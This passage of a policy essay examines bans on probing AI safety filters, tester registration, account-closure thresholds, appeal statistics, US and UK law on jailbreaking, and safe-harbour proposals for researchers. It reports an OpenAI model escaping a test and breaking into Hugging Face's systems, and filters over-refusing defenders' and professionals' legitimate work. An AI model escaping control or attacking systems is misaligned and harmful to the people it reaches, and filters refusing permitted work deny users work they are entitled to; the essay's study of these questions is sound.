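Anthropic has acknowledged that the wording of a request often doesn't show whether the sender means harm. This is even more true of probing, because a researcher studying a filter's refusals and a criminal planning to get past them may send identical requests.

But the provider can judge by more than the request. A tester could register in advance with a name, institution, subject and dates, then work from a known account. Anthropic already verifies people who need adjusted safeguards for security or life sciences work, so it evidently considers such checks practical.

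An attacker could get around registration by stealing a registered account or lying about what the test is for. If the provider can reject applicants for any reason, registration amounts to testing by invitation. A provider that knows which accounts belong to testers could also treat them differently, so that testers no longer see what ordinary users see. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, suggest letting trusted universities or nonprofits authorise accounts, which would at least stop the provider from choosing the testers.

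Even imperfect registration weakens the case for a total ban. A provider that sees only an anonymous user's requests has good reason to assume malicious intent, but it has much less reason to assume this of a named researcher who has explained the study beforehand and would risk their career by misusing the results.

### Acting before an attempt succeeds

Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to find that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. It keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days for the same reason, a policy it admits is a real disadvantage with customers. If each attempt had a one in 1,000 chance of success, closing an account after 50 attempts would limit the attacker's overall chance to about 5%, unless the attacker opened another account.

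The provider may not need a ban on probing to do this. Someone who asks for ransomware 50 times is already breaking the rules against malicious hacking. OpenAI revokes access when it detects people trying to plan violence with its tools, whether or not the tools help them. In its usage policies, it also reserves the right to withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or anyone else, so it could suspend a suspicious account without proving a violation.

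The ban mainly adds a way to stop people who work out what a filter blocks by sending requests that are each harmless on their own. It also forbids uninvited research, so attackers gain nothing by claiming to be researchers.

The ban may also deter the wrong people. Anthropic itself doesn't rely on its terms alone. It backed its rule against building competing models with the hidden safeguard that Willison objected to.

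Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, study deterrence with a mathematical model. Some of the players in it report the flaws they find, and others exploit or sell them. Each player decides which system to examine, if any. When n players examine the same system, player i finds the flaw first with probability

p_i = w(s_i) / (w(s_1) + w(s_2) + … + w(s_n))

where s is a player's skill and w is a function that rises with skill. Examining an "open" system costs nothing, while examining a "closed" one has a cost. Openness here includes documentation, but also payments to researchers and promises not to sue them. A ban on testing therefore makes a system more closed.

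Suppose a tester and an attacker each have a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw in a filter. The flaw is worth $1,000 to the tester, in bounties and reputation, and $50,000 to the attacker, so their expected gains are $100 and $5,000. If a ban imposes an expected cost of $500 on each, through lost accounts and legal risk, it deters the tester but not the attacker.

Park and Park prove that this effect holds for many players and many systems if attackers tend to gain more from a flaw and there are enough players. In every equilibrium (a state in which nobody would gain by acting differently), a closed system is more likely than an open one to have its flaws found first by someone who will exploit them. They argue that the required number of players is realistic. For example, if five people on average examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7%.

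The theorem doesn't settle the question for filters. In the model, a player who commits the resources to examine a system gets to finish, but a provider may close an attacker's account partway through. A provider can also open its filter only to chosen testers. Other differences from the model weaken the case for the ban. An attacker with a throwaway account loses little if suspended, while a researcher may lose access needed for other work.

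The ban therefore does little to deter serious attackers. Any protection it gives must come mostly from detection, and the provider can detect and suspend attackers without forbidding everyone else to test the filters.

### Relying on invited testers

Anthropic wants to find major jailbreaks first, together with its safety partners, and fix them before malicious people can use them. According to its June statement, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. Invited testers may also learn which layer stopped them, as OpenAI's did with Astra. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider often can't tell whether the model, a filter or the app blocked a request.

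However, the provider chooses who gets access, what they test and for how long. Longpre and colleagues say researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to join the company's programmes, while applicants without connections sometimes got no reply. They suspect that backlogs were part of the reason. This evidence comes from informal conversations in early 2024 among people who wanted more access. But even a company acting in good faith has a conflict of interest when it picks its own testers, because it will tend to pick people who ask the questions it already considers important.

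Even if the premise covers only serious flaws, and providers have every reason to want to find those, they also decide which flaws count as serious. Anthropic's draft scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it requires and how easily others can obtain it. These criteria are sensible for jailbreaks, but they don't cover a filter that blocks a patient's harmless question, or a chatbot that gives a distressed teenager bad advice without any jailbreak. A provider could do everything possible to find jailbreaks and still learn little about such failures.

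Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, partly addresses the complaint about favoritism. Security researchers can use it to submit potential cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 without knowing anyone at the company. People who find that Claude gives harmful or biased answers can also report them by email or in the app. But accepting a report doesn't mean permitting the work that produced it, and the HackerOne programme, as announced, covers only cybersecurity.

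### The providers' other reasons

A ban on probing may protect the provider as well as the public. Swire's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006) treats security and competition as two largely independent influences on what companies disclose. A provider's commercial reason for secrecy therefore doesn't refute its safety reason, but it does mean that the safety reason has to justify the ban by itself.

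The best-documented commercial motive is protection against *distillation*, or training a new model on an existing model's outputs. Anthropic reports that it has identified large-scale attempts to distill Claude, and it built a classifier for Fable 5 to detect more of them. OpenAI also restricts distillation on safety grounds, saying that it can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. This reason is plausible, though it also serves OpenAI's commercial interests. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos model, is powerful* reported that forum users widely saw Anthropic's hidden limits on help with building language models as anticompetitive. Fear of copying provides little support for a ban on safety testing, however, because Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict distillation in separate rules.

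In many countries, creating child sexual abuse material is a crime whatever the purpose, and a test that got past the filter would create it. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit such material, including when AI generates it, and report it to authorities. The argument for banning all uninvited tests in this area is strong, because the tester can't prevent the harm by keeping the result private. The same argument doesn't apply to tests of whether a filter blocks harmless questions.

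There is less evidence that providers worry about computing costs. OpenAI's usage policies don't mention them, and anyone who tests through the API pays for it. At Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 300 requests of 200 tokens each, with answers of 1,000 tokens, would cost the tester $15.60. A very large test could strain the system, but so could any other heavy use, and providers can limit the volume of requests whatever their purpose.

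Providers may also worry about liability. A published test could become evidence in court that a company knew about a flaw, and a ban lets the company argue that a user who obtained dangerous instructions had broken its rules. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy gives this as a reason for the ban. Longpre and colleagues write that companies can reduce lawsuits, dangerous headlines and damage to their public image by limiting researchers' access. They base this on the history of social media platforms, so it is evidence that AI companies could be tempted to limit access but doesn't show that they banned probing for this reason.

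The same is true of the wish to avoid embarrassment. The most suggestive evidence of this motive is xAI's former ban on benchmarking its business services, because comparing Grok with its rivals doesn't require getting past any safeguard. But OpenAI published SecureBio's finding that Astra answered some requests it should have refused. A company trying to hide every weakness would have left that out, though publishing an invited tester's results is easier than letting strangers publish theirs.

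### Someone else's vault or one's own kettle

A supporter of the ban might compare uninvited probing to trying the lock on someone else's vault. The tester may mean well, but the guard can't know that, and the contents belong to other people. The comparison partly fits, because the filter runs on the provider's computers and the public would suffer if the test taught an attacker something. But a tester who gets past the filter obtains text rather than other people's valuables, and the danger depends on what the text contains and who else sees it.

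A vault is also harder to reach than software. Swire contrasts a walled city, where an attacking army suffers heavy losses, with software that anyone can attack safely from home. On a security mailing list, the hacker Dave Aitel (2004) argued that even Swire underrated the difference, because people notice a stolen chair but may not notice that someone has hacked them. A provider can notice attacks more easily than most victims of hacking because it can log every request, but it still has to recognise the attack among millions of ordinary conversations.

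A critic of the ban might instead compare a chatbot to a kettle. Consumer groups can test whether kettles overheat, and they can buy them in ordinary shops so that the manufacturer can't choose a good one for them. A parent whose child uses a chatbot has a similar interest in independent tests of its filter. But a subscriber buys only access to the model, and a jailbreak may work for every user until the provider fixes it, whereas making one kettle overheat in a test doesn't give anyone a way to damage other people's kettles. The comparison fits an open-weight guard model much better, since the tester runs their own copy.

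Asking Fable 5 about natural selection in giraffes to see whether the filter blocks the question is like an ordinary product test, while repeatedly trying to get working ransomware out of it is more like an attempt to break through security. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing does not distinguish between the two.

### Limits on volume, subject and publication

The argument is strong against anonymous, repeated attempts to obtain dangerous material, but weak against an academic who sends each of 300 published prompts once from a named account. The academic isn't adjusting each prompt in response to the last result, so the test is a poor way to learn how to get past the filter. A total ban is simpler than a set of limits, and a provider might reasonably prefer a rule that leaves no room for dispute. But if the provider can already suspend suspicious accounts, that simplicity seems too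 small a benefit to justify forbidding tests that carry almost no risk.

Limiting the number of requests would reduce what attackers can learn through repetition, but also what honest testers can establish. If a filter stops all 300 harmful requests in a representative sample, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, using the usual rule for 95% confidence of dividing three by the number of tests. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 requests without a failure. A provider could allow anyone a few hundred requests and reserve larger tests for people who register.

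Providers could set limits by subject, according to the harm a successful test would do. The case for a complete ban is strongest for child sexual abuse material. For weapons and hacking, where one answer may be dangerous, a provider can reasonably require permission before anyone tries to obtain a working answer. It has no comparable reason to require permission to count how many homework questions a filter blocks, or to check whether a chatbot tells someone with chest pains to call an ambulance.

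Publishing security flaws has been controversial for decades. Granick (2004) described calls to restrict it so that fewer people would know how to attack computers. The usual compromise is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. This should work especially well for hosted filters, because the provider can fix them without telling anyone. Swire noted that a software maker, by contrast, has to tell a huge number of users about a patch, so the secret is likely to leak.

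Posting a working jailbreak before it is fixed would also raise its severity score on Anthropic's scale, where techniques that are easier to obtain score higher. Publishing only how often a filter failed would avoid most of that danger. But any delay in publication needs an end date, or a company could use it to hide an embarrassing result.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends rules of this general kind. Its proposal would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and suspension, but only if they could show that they had followed conditions published in advance.

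## How the rules are enforced, from warnings to lawsuits

A provider rarely needs a court to enforce its rules, because it controls access to the model. It can warn a user or restrict or close the account, and the user then has to persuade the company that it made a mistake. The law matters mainly when closing an account isn't enough, such as when an attacker is using other people's accounts. It also matters to honest testers, who may worry about facing legal action as well as losing their accounts.

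### From a flag to a closed account

A single flag usually blocks one answer, and several may lead to a warning. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, for breaking its terms of service, or for signing up from a country it doesn't serve. Users can dispute a warning by email. To appeal a ban, they have to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. Banned users can still delete their account and export their data, although Anthropic may withhold some of the data depending on the violation.

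A provider can restrict what an account can do, which is a step between a warning and a ban. OpenAI does this with accounts it considers higher risk. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity, which affects even members whose own accounts are in good standing. Any member can request a review.

For businesses that use Claude through the API, Anthropic bases its warnings on violations across the whole account, so the publisher of the nursing app could receive a warning because of one student. If the app sends a million harmless requests a month and the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of them, the account gets 500 flags a month without any misuse. A sensible limit would have to depend on the share of requests flagged or on flags per student, which the provider can count only if the publisher sends an identifier for each student.

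Some cases start with a user's report rather than a classifier. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which European law requires for some features of the Claude app, describes a system that combines these reports with the company's own detection.

Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material outside the company much sooner than other violations. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house that passes such reports to the police. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images.

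### Keeping records long enough to see a pattern

A provider can act on repeated attempts only if it keeps a record of them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, and that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. A system that discarded each request after checking it would miss both.

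Anthropic already kept the conversations of people who use its own apps. The 30-day rule that came with Fable 5 in June 2026 therefore affected businesses with *zero data retention*, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests and answers. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic would therefore have very little to compare if an attacker sent only one request a month and none were flagged.

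Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model on these terms. A bank or law firm may have strict rules about who can see its clients' information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative, which the company said it had designed with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. The announcement came with Fable 5.1, and OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

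The customer's staff can often judge a flag better than Anthropic can. A bank's security team can find out whether an employee had permission to attack a test server, which Anthropic can't learn from the text. Anthropic says that some misuse involves stolen business logins, and a company has good reason to want to know about those. But if the company's managers are responsible for the misuse, sending them the flags won't stop it.

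Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready. It temporarily gave up the monitoring it considers necessary for such capable models, presumably because it knew who these customers were and trusted them. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that everyone else must still turn on 30-day retention unless Anthropic has expressly authorised an exception.

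### How many flags should close an account?

Suppose a provider closes any account that collects four flags in a month, and its filter flags 80% of an attacker's attempts. The attacker gets an average of 4 / 0.8 = 5 attempts per account, one of them unflagged. With 20 accounts, the attacker gets about 100 attempts, about 20 of them unflagged, though the model may still refuse those. The rule therefore works much better if new accounts are hard to obtain.

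Now consider a harmless user who sends 1,500 requests a month, with a false positive rate of 0.05%. This user expects 1,500 × 0.0005 = 0.75 flags. If the flags are independent, the chance of four or more is

1 − e^(−0.75) × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75²/2 + 0.75³/6) ≈ 0.7%

At that rate, the provider would close about 7,300 of every million such accounts each month. If there were also 1,000 attackers and the provider caught them all, only about 12% of the closed accounts would belong to attackers.

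Without the monthly reset, the harmless user would collect an average of nine flags in a year and have about a 98% chance of reaching four. A provider that keeps long histories therefore needs to let old flags expire or give them less weight.

A security engineer has a much bigger problem. If the filter flags 2% of the engineer's 50 daily requests, that is one flag a day, and the account reaches the limit in about four days. Doubling the limit helps almost everyone except the engineer:

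| Flags that close an account | Attacker's average attempts per account | Of these, unflagged | Ordinary user's chance of closure in a month | Security engineer's average time to closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | About 0.7% | 4 days |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | About one in a million | 8 days |

The ordinary user is flagged only rarely and by accident, so requiring more flags before closing an account makes a wrongful closure very unlikely. But the engineer's work regularly triggers flags, and any limit that stops an attacker within a few days would also close the engineer's account. The same would be true of a toxicologist or a virologist.

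Real flags aren't independent either. Someone who asks about a toxin often has ten more questions about it, so a student could use up the month's flags in one evening.

A provider can reduce these errors by giving more weight to serious flags, having a person review an account before closing it, or verifying professionals in advance. Each of these measures costs money or can be exploited by attackers, since a criminal may also claim to be a security engineer. But an automatic count of flags, used alone, would mostly punish people whose legitimate work triggers them.

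### Bans and successful appeals

Anthropic publishes figures on its bans every six months. The latest, in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), show a very large increase. The earlier rows of the table come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and January 2026 update. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
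|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more generous. They may also have worked through a backlog, since some appeals concern bans from an earlier period.

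The figures don't give an error rate for safety enforcement, because Anthropic doesn't separate people banned for trying to make weapons or break a filter from people banned for signing up from the wrong country. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts in six months, or 0.4% of the total. If they were wrongly banned as often as those who appealed, the number would be about 1.2 million. The second figure is probably too high, because innocent users have more reason to appeal and someone running hundreds of spam accounts may open more instead. But some innocent users don't appeal, especially if they had a free account.

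OpenAI's account closures in November 2026 are known only from users' reports, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described as unverified. Some users said they had lost access to their saved chats as well as the service. According to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese report on the same closures, many involved resold API credits, shared subscriptions or software that turned a personal subscription into an API for other people. Other users said they had done none of these things.

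机器之心 found no statement from OpenAI explaining the account closures. It noted that the company had recently begun to limit how many paid accounts could use one device or payment card. Such a limit would make it harder for an attacker to replace a closed account, but the reports don't show that misuse of the model caused the closures. Some users also said they received no email about the closure, so they would not have had the appeal link that OpenAI normally includes.

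No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts, complains that a public post can sometimes get a company to reconsider when a private appeal gets no answer. A dispute that October partly supports this complaint.

### The Samsung television

*Reverse engineering* means taking a finished product apart to learn how it works. In the autumn of 2026, people were using AI coding tools to do this with the software in their own devices. They revived gadgets their manufacturers had abandoned and removed ads from smart televisions. A security researcher who posts as log4j used OpenAI's Codex to study a 2025 Samsung television and published some of the work.

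Two days later, on October 23, OpenAI closed the researcher's account for "Cyber Abuse". The account held about $500 in credit, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The researcher said they had only analyzed their own device locally and had not tried to build an attack. On October 26, an OpenAI engineer responded publicly to the wider complaints. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the engineer, Tarun Gogineni, as saying the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". Gogineni said that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex.

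OpenAI restored the account around November 3, eleven days after closing it. In an email that the researcher posted, the company apologised and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. The email didn't mention reverse engineering or explain what had gone wrong.

OpenAI said the closure was a false positive, and the appeal eventually worked. But the researcher was well known, and the closure had caused an argument that drew in Eric S. Raymond, a prominent figure in open-source software. It is impossible to tell from one case how much the publicity helped. Other people reported similar warnings and restrictions, and an unknown user with the same problem might have waited much longer.

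Koebler saw the restrictions as big AI companies protecting other big companies from customers who want control of their own devices. OpenAI's apology is evidence against this, at least in the log4j case, because a company trying to stop the practice would be unlikely to restore the account and say the practice was allowed. Gogineni's explanation fits better. A person who spends weeks taking software apart sends many requests that resemble an attacker's, and the flags accumulate.

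Anthropic, by contrast, may have intended some of its blocks. Users of Claude Code reported that its safety checks stopped similar work, and 新智元 reported that Anthropic had confirmed a restriction on cloning games. Anthropic had already decided to block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which manufacturers usually ship their software. An appeal against an intentional block could succeed only if Anthropic changed its rule or approved the user for different safeguards.

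### Leaving for open models

Some professionals switch to other models when filters block their work. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Its security team wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first tried leading commercial models, but their filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. The team then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers.

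The attacker turned out to be an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reported fears that American filters would push customers towards Chinese competitors. It quoted Lukasz Olejnik, a security consultant and researcher at King's College London, who argued that restricting defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers still have capable models. OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

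Hugging Face said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised having a capable model ready to run in-house before an attack. This was partly to avoid being blocked and partly to keep stolen passwords and other sensitive data from leaving the company, which would be a concern even with perfect filters.

In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, Bianco (2026) argues that every refusal during an attack delays defenders but not attackers. He says that switching models slowed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face doesn't give the length of any delay, and it says that AI let it finish in hours work that would usually take days. Its case shows that the filters hindered the response, but not that they made the damage worse. Bianco's stronger point is that Hugging Face could switch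 quickly because its business is hosting open models, and that most companies couldn't.

Security companies are now designing products that can switch models when one refuses. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes an alliance of 15 vendors, founded in July, whose proposed design makes the underlying model easy to replace. Vendors would have reason to use several models even if none refused, because tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks found that no single model detected more than 40% of vulnerabilities and that different models found largely different ones.

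Enforcement also weakens when defenders move their work to their own computers, because the provider loses harmless examples that could train its classifier to recognize defensive work. Attackers can move too, and Bianco reports that state-backed groups did so after providers banned them. A ban then makes an attacker's work less convenient, but the provider can no longer see it. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted by AsiaOne, preferred giving different users different levels of access over removing the filters. OpenAI arranged roughly this kind of access for Hugging Face after the attack.

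### Breach of contract

The terms of service are a contract, so a provider can in principle sue a user who breaks them. The provider would have to show that the user agreed to the terms and then broke them. To recover more than a token sum, it would usually also have to prove a loss.

A small test causes the provider hardly any loss. An academic who sends 300 prompts through the API pays for them, and if the model refuses them all, it is hard to say what the provider has lost. The provider could ask a court to order the tester to stop, but closing the account is faster and cheaper. The contract therefore matters more as a basis for closing accounts than as grounds for a lawsuit.

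A lawsuit makes more sense against someone who has built a business on breaking the terms, or who keeps returning under new names. Even then, the provider has to find the person, who may be in another country.

### Is getting past a filter hacking?

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It also allows victims to sue in some cases, usually if they have lost at least $5,000. Researchers have long feared that breaking a website's terms could count as exceeding authorised access, which would let a company make something a crime by banning it in its terms.

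The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but his department's rules limited that use to police work. The court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. It held that the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to obtain.

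A year earlier, in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington considered the case of academics who planned to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. It concluded that merely breaking a public website's terms would not violate the act. The decision is encouraging for the campaign group that wants to pose as a 15-year-old to test a chatbot, though other courts don't have to follow it.

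After *Van Buren*, a paying user who asks a model a forbidden question has a good defence. The provider authorises the account to send requests to the model, so asking for the wrong thing resembles what Van Buren did when he searched a database he was allowed to use, but for the wrong reason.

A provider could reply that the filter is itself a gate, since it blocks certain answers and a jailbreak gets the user past it. But the comparison is imperfect, because the model usually writes the forbidden answer in response to the request rather than retrieving it from a closed file. The provider's argument would be stronger if the user had extracted stored data that was closed to them, such as another customer's conversation. The Supreme Court also expressly left open whether a gate has to be technical or can be a rule in a contract, so the defence isn't certain to succeed.

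A user's legal position can change when a provider closes their account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had accessed Facebook without authorisation by continuing after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop and blocked some of its connections. A researcher who opens a new account under another name after a ban could face the same argument. Appealing the ban would be safest, but a researcher who gets no answer may have to abandon the study.

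Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes unauthorised access a crime. Parliament passed it without a specific defence for good-faith research, so a British tester would have to argue that the access was authorised.

### What prosecutors have promised

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that type of system or its users safer. It also tells prosecutors not to bring charges just because someone broke an ordinary website's terms of service.

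It is less clear whether this covers tests of a model's safeguards. A way to read other people's chats is an ordinary security flaw, while a chatbot that gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice has a safety problem that someone can find without breaking into anything. A jailbreak falls somewhere between the two. HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*).

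HackerOne has a commercial interest in clearer protection for testers, but Cohen's reading follows from the policy's definition. A safety tester accused only of breaching terms might not need the research exception, because the other part of the policy covers that. But the policy binds only federal prosecutors, who could change it. States can still bring charges, and companies can still sue or keep an account closed.

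Criminal cases are much easier when someone has used a model to do something that is already a crime. In October 2024, a Tokyo court gave a suspended prison sentence to a man who had used generative AI to create malware. Prosecutors could charge him with making the malware, whether or not getting a chatbot to produce it was an offence.

### The copyright exemption that researchers didn't get

A separate US law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software counts as a copyrighted work, so researchers worried that getting past a model's safeguards could break this law even if they copied nothing. The Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years.

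In the review that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed that advice. The office took the researchers' concerns seriously but concluded that section 1201 wasn't the main cause of their problems. The obstacles they described came mostly from companies' terms of service and the threat of losing their accounts, which an exemption wouldn't remove.

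The researchers lost, but the reasoning behind the decision partly helps them. If a tester's main risk comes from the contract, typing an unusual request into a chatbot may not be the kind of circumvention that section 1201 forbids. But the office did not rule that all such testing is legal. The exemptions from that review last until October 2027, when the next set is due. In the meantime, an existing exemption for good-faith security research may protect some AI testers, although it raises the same question of whether a safety problem is a security flaw.

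### Two cases about bypassed safeguards

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that the group used stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers, to reach the image generator on its Azure cloud, then sold this access along with software for bypassing the filters. According to Microsoft, users made sexual images of celebrities without the celebrities' consent.

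Microsoft sued the group under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1201 and several other laws. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the defendants, who it said lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Closing accounts would not have been enough here, because the accounts belonged to Microsoft customers whose keys had been stolen. The theft also makes this a much easier hacking case than one against a researcher with a paid account, because the group had no permission to use the customers' accounts for anything. A court could therefore find that the group broke the law without deciding whether getting past a filter is hacking.

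OpenAI used the word "hack" loosely in its dispute with The New York Times. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission, and its complaint showed ChatGPT reproducing long passages from them. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and said the Times had paid someone to hack its products. OpenAI said these results took tens of thousands of attempts, using deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The newspaper's lawyers replied that it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

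OpenAI used the alleged breach of its terms to argue that the Times's evidence was misleading, but it did not sue the Times for hacking. The number of attempts is relevant to how often an ordinary reader would get an article from ChatGPT for free, but much less relevant to whether OpenAI had copied the article, since a model is very unlikely to reproduce long passages of text it was not trained on. In April 2025, the judge allowed the main copyright claims to proceed.

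The accusation could still worry a smaller tester. The Times had lawyers and was already in court, but a graduate student who finds a similar problem might decide not to publish if the company is likely to call the testing hacking. The threat could work even if neither the student nor the company knows how *Van Buren* applies.

### Testing for child abuse images in Britain

In Britain, making an indecent image of a child is a crime even if the image is artificial, so a developer or charity that tested an image generator's safeguards could commit the offence if the safeguards failed. Testers could therefore look for such failures only indirectly or after criminals had found them.

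In November 2025, the British government proposed dealing with this through an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that lets ministers authorise particular organisations to carry out these tests. They can include AI developers and child-protection groups such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and works to have them removed. The amendment also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It sets conditions on how testers handle the material, so that the tests don't put images into circulation.

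This exception covers only approved organisations, so it would not protect a curious user or a journalist working alone. Authorisation removes only the risk of prosecution, so to test a hosted model, the charity would still need an account and the provider's permission to try to get past its safeguards.

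## The argument for protecting uninvited testers

Someone who tests a chatbot without an invitation depends on the provider's goodwill, because the provider can close the account or threaten to sue. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked providers to give up part of that power by promising a *safe harbour* to people who test in good faith and keep to stated conditions. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. The argument has four premises:

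1. Many harms appear only after release, and only in particular languages, groups or uses.
2. The testers whom providers choose are too few and too dependent on the providers to find all of these harms.
3. Terms that forbid testing, backed by suspensions, discourage other people from looking.
4. Providers can protect honest testers without protecting attackers if they set conditions.

Therefore, providers should promise not to sue or suspend outsiders who meet the conditions.

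### Policies and suspensions in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024:

| Company | Promise not to sue testers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives some reason for a block | Offers an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For security research and academic research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | For security research only | Yes | No | No |
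| Meta | For security research only | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No formal promise, but permits adversarial attacks on conditions | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI's policy came closest to the proposal. The company had extended its protections to academic safety research after reading an early draft, although the proposal's authors found the scope of the new wording unclear. Anthropic and Meta each reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so their promises offered little protection to someone whose findings embarrassed the company.

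At least one provider has allowed uninvited attacks under a few simple conditions. Cohere's usage policy permitted adversarial attacks on its API if testers reported harmful outputs immediately and used those outputs only to document the attack.

A company's written policy may not match how it treats people. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had an appeals process but suspended researchers more often than any other company the authors knew of. They had also heard of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The authors withheld most details to protect the people involved, so readers can't count the cases or judge whether the suspensions were fair.

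The artist Reid Southen worked with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to show that Midjourney could produce near-copies of images from films. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Replacing a suspended account can be expensive, because the company may keep the subscription fee and block the user's credit card and email address. Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten users with suspension or legal action over this kind of research.

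The evidence that such threats deter other people comes from the authors' informal conversations. Some researchers waited until someone else had tried a method without losing an account. Others chose milder subjects or shared their findings only with personal contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without an account. Researchers may also worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test, as Longpre said in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, and a safe harbour wouldn't remove that worry.

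The paper acknowledges that its sample leaves out people who never started such research, and that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. Its evidence makes it likely that the rules deterred some researchers, but doesn't show how many studies they prevented. A survey asking researchers which projects they had abandoned, and why, would be more informative.

### Failures that outsiders exposed

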